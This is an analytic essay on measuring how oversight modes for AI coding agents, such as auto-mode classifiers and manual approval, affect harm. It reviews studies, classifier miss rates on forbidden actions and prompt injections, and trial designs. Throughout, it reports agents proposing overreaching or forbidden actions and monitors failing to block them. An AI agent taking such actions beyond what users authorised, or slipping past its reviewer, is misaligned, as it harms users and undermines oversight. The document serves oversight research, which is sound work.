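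It does so because β averages two comparisons. The first compares the August plans with plans that hadn't changed yet, which correctly gives (10 − 12) − (8 − 8) = −2. The second compares the September plans with the August plans, which gives (6 − 8) − (5 − 10) = +3. The August plans were still improving because of auto mode, but the regression subtracts that improvement as if it would have happened anyway.

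The economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published a solution in 2021. Their method estimates a separate effect for each group and period, using only groups that haven't changed yet, or never will, as the comparison:

effect for group g in period t = (change in g since its last period before the launch) − (the same change in groups still without the new default).

The analyst then averages these effects with weights that suit the question, for example by plan or by time since launch. Each comparison still depends on parallel trends, but a growing effect in one group no longer biases the estimate for another.

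In the example, the method gives −2 for the August plans in early September and no estimate for October, because by then no group still has the old default. Claude Code's launch has the same limit, because auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan from 28 September. These comparisons therefore cover about six weeks and can't show how the effect developed over a year.

On cloud platforms, the default for scripts changed to auto mode on 29 September and back on 16 October. If harm had changed after the first date and returned to its old level after the second, coincidence would be a less likely explanation. But a script usually has nobody present to answer a permission prompt, so the result would be weak evidence about manual approval.

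A company can avoid relying on parallel trends by choosing launch dates at random. For example, if Anthropic had to notify Enterprise administrators anyway, it could have switched organisations in random order over several weeks. The organisations switched early would then differ from those switched late only by chance.

Jonathan Roth and Sant'Anna showed in 2023 that random dates also allow more precise methods. Difference-in-differences subtracts the whole gap from before the launch. With random dates, that gap is due only to chance, so the analyst can subtract whatever fraction of it gives the most precise estimate.

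The benefit of subtracting only a fraction of the earlier gap in harm, rather than all of it, depends on how well an organisation's past harm predicts its future harm. Suppose the correlation between the periods before and after the launch is 0.2, which is plausible for rare accidents, and harm has the same variance in both periods. Difference-in-differences, which subtracts the whole gap, then has 1.6 times the variance of comparing harm only after the launch, because subtracting the earlier gap mostly adds noise. Subtracting the best fraction lowers this ratio to 0.96. With a correlation of 0.9, the ratios are 0.20 for difference-in-differences and 0.19 for the best fraction, so using the fraction improves precision only slightly.

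### Microsoft's rollout of coding agents

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied a staged rollout at Microsoft, their employer. Microsoft gave selected divisions and individuals access to Claude Code from late 2025, and engineers could use a preview of GitHub's Copilot CLI before its general release in February 2026. The study measured merged pull requests rather than harm, but it had the same problem that people chose for themselves whether to use the tools.

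The main analysis followed engineers who used either tool between 5 and 11 January. The researchers split a sample of engineers who never used the tools into ten groups, and modelled how these adopters' daily output had related to the groups' output over the previous 461 days. They then used the groups' later output to predict what the adopters would have produced up to 29 April without the tools. This is a form of synthetic control, which builds a comparison to match the adopters' history instead of assuming that any one group has a parallel trend.

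Adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The increase was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested whether adopters were already pulling ahead by repeating the analysis as if the rollout had begun on 6 October 2025. The estimate was −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%. That makes an existing trend an unlikely explanation for the whole 24%. But the test can't detect a cause that began in January, such as engineers trying the tools because they had just started a project with a lot of code to write.

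The choice of comparison group may also have inflated the result. Engineers who went on leave or moved to other work in February had less chance to try the tools, so they were more likely to be counted as non-users. Their falling output would lower the output predicted for adopters. The October test would not detect this either, because both groups included only engineers who were merging code shortly before the rollout.

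A second analysis compared each adopter's weeks with one another, rather than comparing adopters with other people, and allowed for changes that affected the whole company. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used a tool on three days than in weeks without it, and 50.1% more when they used it on five or more days. But weeks can also differ for other reasons. An engineer on holiday, for example, neither uses the tool nor merges much code. The researchers treat these figures as an association, because weeks of heavy use may also involve easier tasks.

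The researchers could have used the staged access for a stronger test by comparing all engineers in divisions that received Claude Code early with all those in divisions that received it later, whether or not they used it. Individual enthusiasm would then not have determined each engineer's group, although Microsoft's reasons for choosing the early divisions might still have biased the comparison.

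Grouping people by division would also have reduced spillover between the groups. Engineers had about three times the odds of trying Copilot CLI when more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager had recently used it, compared with when none had. Influence between colleagues plausibly explains part of this difference, though similar people may also tend to work together. If oversight modes spread in the same way, a company that staggers a new default should switch whole teams or organisations together, so that people who switch early don't change how the comparison group works.

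## Test oversight in controlled experiments

In a controlled experiment, the researcher decides who or what reviews each command, so people's reasons for picking a mode can't affect the result. The researcher also knows which commands are dangerous and can measure the catch rate, the share of those commands that a reviewer blocks. The catch rate is only one part of the harm rate, which also depends on how often the agent proposes dangerous commands and how often damage follows.

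### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment built for the study. The testers knew they would be evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

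Testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic adds that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
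| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Because each command went to both a tester and the classifier, neither could look better by getting easier commands. The 247 commands on which they agreed add equally to both catch rates, so the whole difference comes from the other 806:

(800 − 6) / 1,053 = 75.4 percentage points,

with a 95% confidence interval from about 73 to 78. This interval treats the 1,053 commands as separate cases. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the study used. If it repeated a few dozen many times, the result would be weaker evidence about dangerous commands in general.

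The table also shows that these testers would have added little to the classifier. They caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If a tester had reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, the combined catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Even with pairing, the testers' situation differed from a developer's. They worked on unfamiliar code, where it is harder to tell which files matter, and a bad approval could not destroy their own data, so developers might do better on their own projects. But every tester saw the dangerous command, while nearly half of active command-line users have a broad rule that lets many commands run without a prompt. The catch rate of manual approval in real use could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

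The planted commands may also have been unusually easy for the classifier, which compares each action with the user's request. A command unrelated to the tester's task would stand out, but in real sessions a dangerous step often looks like a reasonable way to finish the job. The classifier missed 17% of such actions in Anthropic's earlier test, which had only 52 cases, so the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. That range includes the 11% of planted commands that auto mode missed, so the earlier test is too small to show whether real cases are harder.

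Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers blocked, or how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. These counts matter because a reviewer that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless. In the earlier test, the classifier's fast first stage missed 6.6% of the real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first one flags, cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

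### Fatigue, and how common the threats are

Anthropic reports that testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The flat rate makes it unlikely that the fall happened because later commands were more difficult. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say how the timing of the dangerous command was chosen, so it may not have been randomised.

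Presenting the dangerous command at a random moment would still cause a problem if testers worked at different speeds, because only testers who reach the 50th prompt can receive a dangerous command that late. Suppose half of the testers read carefully, block 29% of dangerous commands and never reach 50 prompts. The other half click quickly, block 5% and see 80 prompts. Testers would catch 17% of early dangerous commands and 5% of late ones, although nobody's attention had declined. A better design would give everyone the same number of prompts, randomly choose the position of the dangerous one in advance and record who stopped early.

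*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) provides a partial check using a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. It covers over 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. Wauters grouped the runs by how many commands the player completed, which makes it less likely that fast players are compared with slow ones. In every group, the miss rate fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end. But players were also running out of time by then, so either hurry or fatigue could explain the rise.

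The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, nearly five times the testers' rate. But players knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats. Someone who expects a threat in every third command will probably read more closely than someone who has just approved dozens of harmless ones. Real work is much more like approving dozens of harmless commands, so the game probably overstates how much people catch. The players also chose to take part, and some may have played many times.

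About 35% of players in the game caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players blocked a routine command that clears old build files 45% of the time. Miss rates varied by the kind of threat, from 12% for obviously destructive commands to 35% for commands that went beyond the task, such as reading stored cloud credentials.

### An experiment with three permission designs

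Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, including email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the day's goals, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget without being asked.

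| Permission design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or deny every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and passes the rest to the user | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The second design does not test auto mode, whose classifier blocks actions itself. Yan's model could only allow an action or refer it to the user. It referred all seven overreach actions, so users made every decision behind the 53.9% figure. If the model had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all seven overreach actions and three of the eleven necessary ones.

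The first two designs do compare how people decide when they see 18 prompts instead of 10. The difference of about 6 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Even if every decision were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +14 points, so the experiment provides no clear evidence that fewer prompts made people more careful.

Standing rules did worse because people seldom used them to decide anything in advance. Participants could set each of four categories, such as spending money, to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran under this design, 133 had the user's approval at the time. After adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than people in the second group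 (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Yan first assigned people randomly across all three designs, then recruited more for the standing-rules group alone because it was small. Nineteen of its 35 members joined this way. Randomisation could not balance any differences between them and the earlier recruits, because none of the later recruits went into the other groups. When Yan repeated the analysis with only the 94 people from the first stage, the gaps were 25.0 and 19.0 points, so the later recruits don't explain the result.

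A second concern is that those 94 people split unevenly, into groups of 34, 44 and 16. If everyone had an equal chance of each design, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 600 experiments. More people may have given up in the standing-rules group, which had an extra setup step. If so, the people who finished could differ between groups even without the later recruitment.

The experiment also measured overreach rather than harm. Among people asked to approve each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Some who approved the call may have thought it was a good idea. A study of harm would need to separate approvals that people would stand by from those they gave without thinking.

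### Which reviewers catch mistakes

Users also check an agent's finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 participants six short Python tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks provided but broke one of the requirements. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

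Participants looked for problems beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks, for example by running the code or questioning the agent. But they produced evidence that exposed the defect in only 35 tasks, and recognised the defect in 30. Counting the tests and messages in a log would therefore make oversight look much better than it was.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that success was associated with participants' self-rated skill in Python, but not with how much they had used AI agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. The evidence is thin, with only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but it is another reason not to treat the number of past sessions as a measure of skill.

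Participants' success rate also rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after they saw the results of their first solutions. Real users often don't learn what they missed. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

If skill matters as much for approving commands, the testers' average catch rate of 13.6% could hide large differences between them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the average could mean that about one tester in seven would catch every such command, or that every tester would catch about one in seven. This matters for advice because, in the first case, auto mode might increase risk for the careful testers. Planting several dangerous commands per tester would help distinguish the two cases.

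However, developers who review code carefully may not be as careful when approving actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code often approved at least one type of action without close review.

### Tests of classifiers on fixed cases

Developers and outside researchers also test classifiers on collections of dangerous actions, without comparing them to human reviewers. The share of these actions that classifiers miss varies widely. *Measuring the Permission Gate* introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 test requests. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later used the same requests to test newer versions of three products. One of the three is Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba.

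| Source and cases | Product | Dangerous or unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions beyond what users authorised | Claude Code | 17% |
| Anthropic, synthetic attempts to send data out | Claude Code | 5.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, synthetic actions beyond what users authorised | Codex | 9.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, synthetic prompt injections | Codex | 0.7% |
| *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ambiguous requests | Claude Code | 81% |
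| Yang and colleagues, same requests | Claude Code | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues, same requests | Codex | 93% |
| Yang and colleagues, same requests | Qwen Code | 80% |

AmPermBench is deliberately difficult. Each request asks the agent to do something like cancel old computing jobs, but leaves the limits vague and places permitted and forbidden targets side by side. *Measuring the Permission Gate* found that auto mode let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions. The classifier evaluated 91 of the 142 and missed 70% of those 91. The paper warns against comparing these figures with Anthropic's 17%, which came from ordinary work.

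Much of the difficulty came from missing information. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor any earlier output, such as a rule that users may delete only their own files. When they added the rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. A high miss rate on AmPermBench therefore partly measures the effect of vague requests, and it may be weak evidence of how well a classifier judges actions when the user has been clear.

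Results also varied when the same test was repeated. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions during the original tasks, then 10 and 16 when Yang and colleagues submitted the same actions again. In another test, replacing the classifier's model with the stronger Opus 5.5 reduced misses from 10 to 1, but only because the new model refused to give a verdict on every action that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

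None of these tests can rank auto mode against manual approval. Anthropic's 52 real cases can't be reused to rank them either. Some are in the collection because an employee denied the action, so people would automatically score well on those cases.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* compared auto mode with bypass mode, using the same model and requests. The agent finished the job without touching a forbidden target in 32.8% of tasks in auto mode and 29.7% in bypass mode. The difference is about four tasks out of 128, which could be due to chance.

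### From catch rate to harm rate

A catch rate becomes a harm rate through two further quantities:

harms per user = dangerous proposals per user × share missed × chance that a missed one causes damage.

The counts from Yang and colleagues show why the first quantity matters. On the same 128 tasks, Claude Code's agent proposed 24 forbidden actions and its classifier missed 13, while Codex's agent proposed 84 and its reviewer missed 78. Codex's miss rate was 1.7 times as high, but six times as many forbidden actions got through, because its agent also proposed 3.5 times as many. When the agents repeated the tasks with explicit rules, none proposed a forbidden action, so the miss rate no longer mattered.

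OpenAI's figures also show why denials are a poor substitute for a count of dangerous proposals. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex's Auto-review approved 99.1% of a separate sample of requests that users had approved. At that rate, it would deny six or seven of every 720 such requests, about as many as the seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions. Users might therefore have approved all seven of the denied requests.

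The estimated chance of damage has to be based on the actions that the reviewer misses, which may differ from those it catches. Suppose agents make 900 dangerous proposals that each have a 1% chance of causing damage if they run, and 100 that each have a 50% chance. One reviewer misses 5% of the first kind and 40% of the second, so its overall catch rate is 91.5%. Another misses 20% of the first kind and 5% of the second, for a catch rate of 81.5%. The first reviewer has the better catch rate but allows about 20 damaging events on average, compared with about 4 for the second.

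A stricter reviewer can also lead people to stop using it. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustration with Codex's restrictions led users to switch to Full Access, which has no review. If a strict reviewer misses 5% of dangerous actions but a tenth of its users switch to a mode like this, the average miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%, assuming that all users receive the same number of dangerous proposals. A more lenient reviewer that missed 12% but kept all its users would let fewer dangerous actions through.

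Finally, a safer reviewer may encourage people to delegate riskier work. The invented figures below are for 1,000 developers over a month.

| Mode and work | Dangerous proposals | Share missed | Chance of damage | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval, usual work | 200 | 60% | 20% | 24 |
| Auto mode, same work | 200 | 15% | 20% | 6 |
| Auto mode, riskier work | 800 | 15% | 30% | 36 |

Auto mode catches 85% of dangerous proposals, compared with 40% under manual approval, so it reduces harm by three-quarters if the work stays the same. But if developers start leaving the agent to run overnight and giving it production jobs, it may make four times as many dangerous proposals, and each missed one may be more likely to cause damage. Harm would then be 50% higher than under manual approval, despite the higher catch rate.

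In Anthropic's tester study, testers missed 86.4% of dangerous commands and auto mode missed 11.0%. If damage were equally likely after each miss, dangerous proposals would have to increase almost eightfold to cancel auto mode's benefit. For a careful developer who misses only 30%, about a 2.7-fold increase would be enough. An experiment with fixed tasks can't measure how much delegation changes, because the researcher chooses the agent's work. Measuring that requires a live trial in which people choose their own tasks.

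## Randomise modes or defaults in the live product

In a live trial, people still choose their own work, and the company randomises only part of the oversight. Researchers at Google ran a trial like this on security warnings in 2013 to find out why users of one browser ignored far more of them than users of another.

### The browser-warning experiments

A browser shows a warning when it can't confirm that its connection to a website is secure, and the user can turn back or click through. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million security warnings of several kinds that Chrome and Firefox had shown to real users. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. Firefox may have had the better warning, but people choose their browser, so Firefox users may also have been more cautious.

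The next year, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues published *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, which reported a trial that separated these explanations. They added a copy of Firefox's warning to Chrome and randomly assigned participating installations to show that warning, Chrome's own or one of five variants. Users clicked through 67.9% of Chrome's own warnings and 56.1% of the Firefox-style ones, so the design explained about 12 points of the 37-point gap.

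The real Firefox also showed an extra confirmation box, which the trial left out because Chrome didn't support it. About 15% of Firefox users turned back at that box, so adding it to Chrome might have removed another 8 points. This figure is less certain than the 12 points, because it assumes Chrome users would turn back as often. Even with the extra 8 points, 17 points of the gap must have come from something else, such as differences between the two browsers' users.

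The trial lasted ten days and covered only people who had agreed to send usage statistics. It measured clicks rather than harm, and clicking through a warning is safe when a harmless server mistake caused it.

A study of oversight modes could time its random assignment as the Chrome experiment did. Each copy of Chrome was assigned a warning design only when it was about to show its first warning, so people who never saw a warning didn't dilute the result. In Codex, for example, a company could randomly assign either the user or a model as the reviewer when the agent first asks to leave the sandbox. This would compare the two reviewers well, but it couldn't show whether people delegate riskier work when they know a model will be the reviewer.

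### What to randomise

A company can randomise the mode itself, the starting default, an invitation to switch or the date of a launch.

| What the company randomises | What the trial estimates | What users can still choose | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mode | The average effect of one mode instead of another, among participants | Their tasks, but not their mode | People refuse to join, quit or get round the assigned mode |
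| The starting default | The effect of the default, and the complier effect on people who keep it | Any mode | Most people have already saved a preference, or a launch notice changes how they work |
| An invitation to switch | The effect of the invitation, and the complier effect on people who accept it | Any mode | Few people accept |
| The launch date | The effect of getting a new default earlier | Any mode | The wait is too short, or people switch before their date |

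Fixing each participant's mode gives the most direct comparison, but it is hard to enforce. Participants restricted to manual approval could still use standing rules to approve most commands automatically. The company could suspend these rules, but it would then be testing a stricter form of manual approval than many people use.

A trial that randomises the default mode leaves users free to switch to another. Since auto mode is already the default in Claude Code, Anthropic would have to start a random share of users in manual approval. New users would suit this trial best because they haven't saved a preference.

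To test an invitation, a company could show a one-time prompt like Anthropic's to a random half of the people who use manual approval. If 10% of those invited accept, and auto mode lowers their harm rate by 0.025 percentage points, the rate in the whole invited group falls by only 0.0025 points, which would be very hard to detect. The complier effect would also apply to people who decided to switch, whereas in a trial of defaults it would include many people who never thought about the choice.

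If the company randomises when each organisation gets the new default, the trial can measure effects only until the last organisation switches.

### Users, organisations or sessions

A default assigned to one developer can easily reach colleagues. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that teams can keep permission settings in version control and distribute them to every developer. A starting mode in a project's settings overrides a developer's personal one, so if someone in the manual group adds their starting mode to a shared repository's project settings, colleagues in the auto group will start under manual approval. Codex can also read settings from the repository.

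Harm can also spread between colleagues. Suppose 10,000 sessions under manual approval cause 6 harms, all of which appear in the session that caused them, while 10,000 auto mode sessions cause 4 harms that appear at once and another 4 that appear later, when a colleague's agent runs a faulty script.

| Harms recorded per 10,000 sessions | Auto mode | Manual approval |
|---|---|---|
| Company assigns users separately within each team | 6 | 8 |
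| Company assigns whole organisations | 8 | 6 |

When each team contains equal numbers from both groups, half of the delayed harms appear in manual sessions, so auto mode looks safer. Assigning whole organisations to one group keeps the delayed harms in the auto group and gives the right answer. Tracing each harm back to the session that caused it would also work, but investigators can't always find that session.

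Randomising by organisation also fits how administrators control these products. In Claude Code, nothing can override a managed setting, so assigning a mode to an individual user would have no effect if an administrator had already set the starting mode. Codex has requirements, which users can't override, and admin defaults, which they can change during a session. An organisation could use requirements in a trial that restricts users' options, and admin defaults in one that lets them switch.

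Randomising whole organisations gives less precise estimates, because a company has far fewer customer organisations than users and a few large customers may account for much of the harm. The company can still assign subscribers individually if they work alone.

Assigning each session separately produces the most units and lets the analyst compare the same person's sessions under different modes, but users can react to every assignment. A developer who gets manual approval might restart until auto mode comes up. Another might save a delicate production change for the next manual session, which would make manual approval look more dangerous even if total harm stayed the same. Session-level assignment is better for differences that users can't see, such as two versions of the classifier.

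### From the effect of a default to the effect of a mode

Suppose a company randomly assigns organisations to one of two defaults, with these invented results.

| | Manual default | Auto default |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions in auto mode | 20% | 80% |
| Share of sessions with serious unintended harm | 0.100% | 0.085% |

The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between the groups as assigned, whatever mode people then used:

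0.085% − 0.100% = −0.015 percentage points.

The auto default therefore prevents 1.5 harmful sessions in every 10,000, which is the figure to use when choosing a default.

The default changes the mode in only 60% of sessions (80% − 20%). The other 40% run in the same mode under either default, so they contribute nothing to the difference. The whole reduction must come from the 60%, and dividing by that share gives the complier effect:

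−0.015 / (0.80 − 0.20) = −0.025 percentage points.

For sessions whose mode depends on the default, auto mode prevents 2.5 harmful sessions in every 10,000.

Comparing sessions by the mode people actually used would suggest a much larger effect. The figures below are consistent with the trial's results.

| Sessions | Share | Harm rate, manual approval | Harm rate, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| In auto mode under either default | 20% | Not observed | 0.050% |
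| In whichever mode is the default | 60% | 0.080% | 0.055% |
| Under manual approval with either default | 20% | 0.210% | Not observed |

If the two groups are the same size, the harm rate is 0.053% across all auto mode sessions and 0.132% across all manual ones. That gap of 0.079 percentage points is more than three times the complier effect. Much of the gap exists because people with dangerous work insist on manual approval.

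The middle row isn't directly visible in the logs, but the analyst can calculate it. Sessions under manual approval in the auto-default group all belong to the bottom row, so their rate of 0.210% is known. Manual sessions in the manual-default group have a rate of 0.1125% and mix the middle and bottom rows. Removing the bottom row leaves

(0.80 × 0.1125% − 0.20 × 0.210%) / 0.60 = 0.080%.

A similar calculation gives 0.055% for auto mode. The company can then report that auto mode reduces harm by about 31% in these sessions.

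### When the division is valid

Random assignment alone is enough to estimate the intention-to-treat effect. Estimating the complier effect also requires the default to meet the other conditions for an instrument. Here the default clearly changes which mode people use, and assigning whole organisations limits spillover between the groups.

The default must also affect harm only through the mode. Suppose the auto group sees a launch notice about dangerous commands, which makes people more careful in every mode and lowers harm by 0.003 points. Only 0.012 points of the reduction then come from auto mode, so the true complier effect is −0.020 rather than −0.025. Showing both groups an equivalent notice would remove most of this problem. The condition still holds if auto mode leads people to delegate riskier work, because the mode causes the extra harm.

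Labelling sessions by their final mode can break the assumption that the default affects harm only through the recorded mode. Suppose the default is auto mode, and the agent deletes something before the user switches to manual approval. The session is labelled manual, so the default has caused harm without changing the recorded mode. Labelling sessions by their starting mode avoids this.

Finally, nobody should do the opposite of what the default encourages. Suppose 65% of sessions follow the default, and auto mode lowers their harm rate by 0.020 points. In another 5%, people resent being steered, so they use auto mode under the manual default and manual approval under the auto default. If auto mode raises the harm rate in those sessions by 0.040 points, the auto default protects them by driving them away from auto mode. The overall effect is

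0.65 × (−0.020) − 0.05 × 0.040 = −0.015,

and auto mode use is still 20% and 80% if the remaining sessions split evenly between the two modes. The division again gives −0.025, although the true effect on people who follow the default is −0.020.

Even when every condition holds, the complier effect doesn't apply to people who use manual approval under either default. In the example they have the highest harm rate, and the trial can't show whether auto mode would help them.

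### Preference trials

A preference trial can answer that question. The company divides people at random into two groups, then randomly assigns each person in one group to a mode and lets people in the other choose for themselves. The statistician Gerta Rücker proposed the design in 1989, and *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials* (Walter, Turner and colleagues, 2017) explains how to analyse it.

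Suppose half of all people prefer each mode and everyone runs the same number of sessions. The invented results are as follows.

| Harms per 10,000 sessions | Auto mode | Manual approval |
|---|---|---|
| People the company assigned at random | 10 | 14 |
| People who chose the mode | 6 | 20 |

The raw gap between the choosers is 6 − 20 = −14, while the average effect of auto mode is 10 − 14 = −4. The trial also reveals two rates that nobody observed directly. Half of the people randomly assigned to auto mode would have chosen it, and they should have the same rate as those who did choose it. If a is the rate in auto mode for people who prefer manual approval, then

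10 = ½ × 6 + ½ × a, so a = 14.

Likewise, if b is the rate under manual approval for people who prefer auto mode,

14 = ½ × 20 + ½ × b, so b = 8.

| Harms per 10,000 sessions | Auto mode | Manual approval | Effect of auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who prefer auto mode | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| People who prefer manual approval | 14 | 20 | −6 |
| Everyone | 10 | 14 | −4 |

The raw gap of −14 is therefore the sum of an effect of −2 on the people who chose auto mode and a baseline difference of −12 (8 − 20). In this example, the people who avoid auto mode would benefit from it most. An ordinary randomised trial would measure only the average effect of −4, and a trial of defaults would not measure the effect on anyone who never keeps the default.

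The design also measures harm when people are free to choose their mode. The choice group averages 13 harms per 10,000 sessions, compared with 14 if everyone used manual approval and 10 if everyone used auto mode. *What Can We Learn From A Doubly Randomized Preference Trial?* interprets such trials in terms of instrumental variables. Compared with being assigned to manual approval, being free to choose raises auto mode use from 0% to 50% and lowers harm by 1 per 10,000 sessions. Dividing −1 by 0.5 gives −2, so among people who prefer auto mode, using it instead of manual approval reduces harm by 2 per 10,000 sessions.

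These calculations magnify errors when few people prefer one of the modes. If only 10% prefer manual approval, an error of 1 per 10,000 in the rate for people randomly assigned to auto mode becomes an error of 10 per 10,000 in *a*. Walter and colleagues also point out that this design estimates the average effect less precisely than an ordinary trial of the same size, because the choice group doesn't contribute to that estimate. *Two‐stage randomized trial design for testing treatment, preference, and self‐selection effects* (Shi, Cameron and colleagues, 2020) adapts the design to counts, such as the number of harms per user.

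### When preferences are weak, or assignment changes behaviour

Many users have no preference between modes. In one medical trial that Walter and colleagues discuss, 69% of the people who could choose their treatment had no preference. Rücker assumed either that such people didn't exist or that preferences didn't affect their results, and Walter and colleagues show that both assumptions can bias the estimates.

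For oversight modes, this means the company should ask everyone in the choice group to choose a mode, include "no preference" as an answer, and randomly assign a mode to the people who select it. The company then includes their results in the calculation as a third group. If the choice group started in the product's default instead, people who never looked at the setting would count as having chosen it.

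Suppose 30% prefer auto mode, 20% prefer manual approval and 50% have no preference. If people randomly assigned to auto mode have 10 harms per 10,000 sessions, those who choose it have 6 and those with no preference have 9 in auto mode, the rate for people who prefer manual approval is

(10 − 0.3 × 6 − 0.5 × 9) / 0.2 = 18.5.

Assuming that people with no preference have the average rate of 10 would give 16 instead.

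A company could avoid assigning users to modes they don't want by randomising only those with no preference. *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials* (Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2019) describes medical trials that do this, but their results apply only to people who don't mind which treatment they get.

A preference trial also assumes that a mode has the same effect whether someone chose it or the company assigned it. Knox and colleagues call this the absence of a design effect. This assumption could easily fail for manual approval, which depends on the user's attention. Suppose people who prefer manual approval read prompts less carefully when the company assigns it, so their rate is 22, compared with 20 among people who chose it. In the first example, b would then be 6, not 8, and auto mode would have no effect on the people who prefer it.

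### Trials with three or more modes

With two modes, the choice group and the randomised group are enough to find the effect on the people who choose each mode, but with three they usually aren't. Suppose a third of people would choose auto mode, a third manual approval and a third bypass mode. People randomly assigned to auto mode have 12 harms per 10,000 sessions, and those who choose it have 6. The people who would choose the other two modes must then average 15 in auto mode, but one of those sets could have 5 and the other 25.

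Knox and colleagues therefore calculate bounds, the range of effects that fit the data. They narrow the range by asking everyone which option they prefer before randomising them. Treating these answers as real choices would be simpler but risky, because some people choose differently from what they said. Knox and colleagues found this in an experiment with 3,023 American adults that compared the effects of political news and entertainment programmes. In the group that could choose, 91% of people who had said they would watch entertainment did so, compared with 83% for news that matched a person's politics and 78% for news that opposed their politics.

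These mismatches affected the conclusions. Among people who said they would choose opposing news, it seemed to produce a more negative reaction than entertainment did. Among people who would actually choose it, the bounds on this difference included zero. Similarly, a developer might say they prefer manual approval, then choose auto mode when a deadline is close.

*A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) addresses trials in which people may reject the option they are given. ("LATE", the local average treatment effect, is another name for the complier effect.) The method covers the case in which anyone who rejects an assignment goes back to the favourite they reported earlier. In an invented example, people who name bypass mode as their favourite have a harm rate of 0.30% when the company assigns them to it. When the company assigns similar people to auto mode, 70%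 accept, the rest return to bypass mode, and the group's rate is 0.23%. The effect of auto mode on those who accept it is

(0.23% − 0.30%) / 0.70 = −0.10 percentage points.

The method would fail if some people who rejected auto mode switched to accept edits instead of returning to bypass mode. A trial of defaults has a similar problem if the new default draws people from both manual approval and bypass mode, because the complier effect then averages the effect of leaving manual approval with the effect of leaving bypass mode.

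### People who refuse to take part

People who depend on one mode may not join a trial that could take it away. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in a trial of AI coding tools that began in August 2025 (METR, 2026). METR paid 57 experienced open-source developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects. The developers described each task before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

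A growing share of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. One developer compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. Of those who joined, 30–50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. Pay probably contributed too, since it was lower than the $150 an hour METR had offered in an earlier study.

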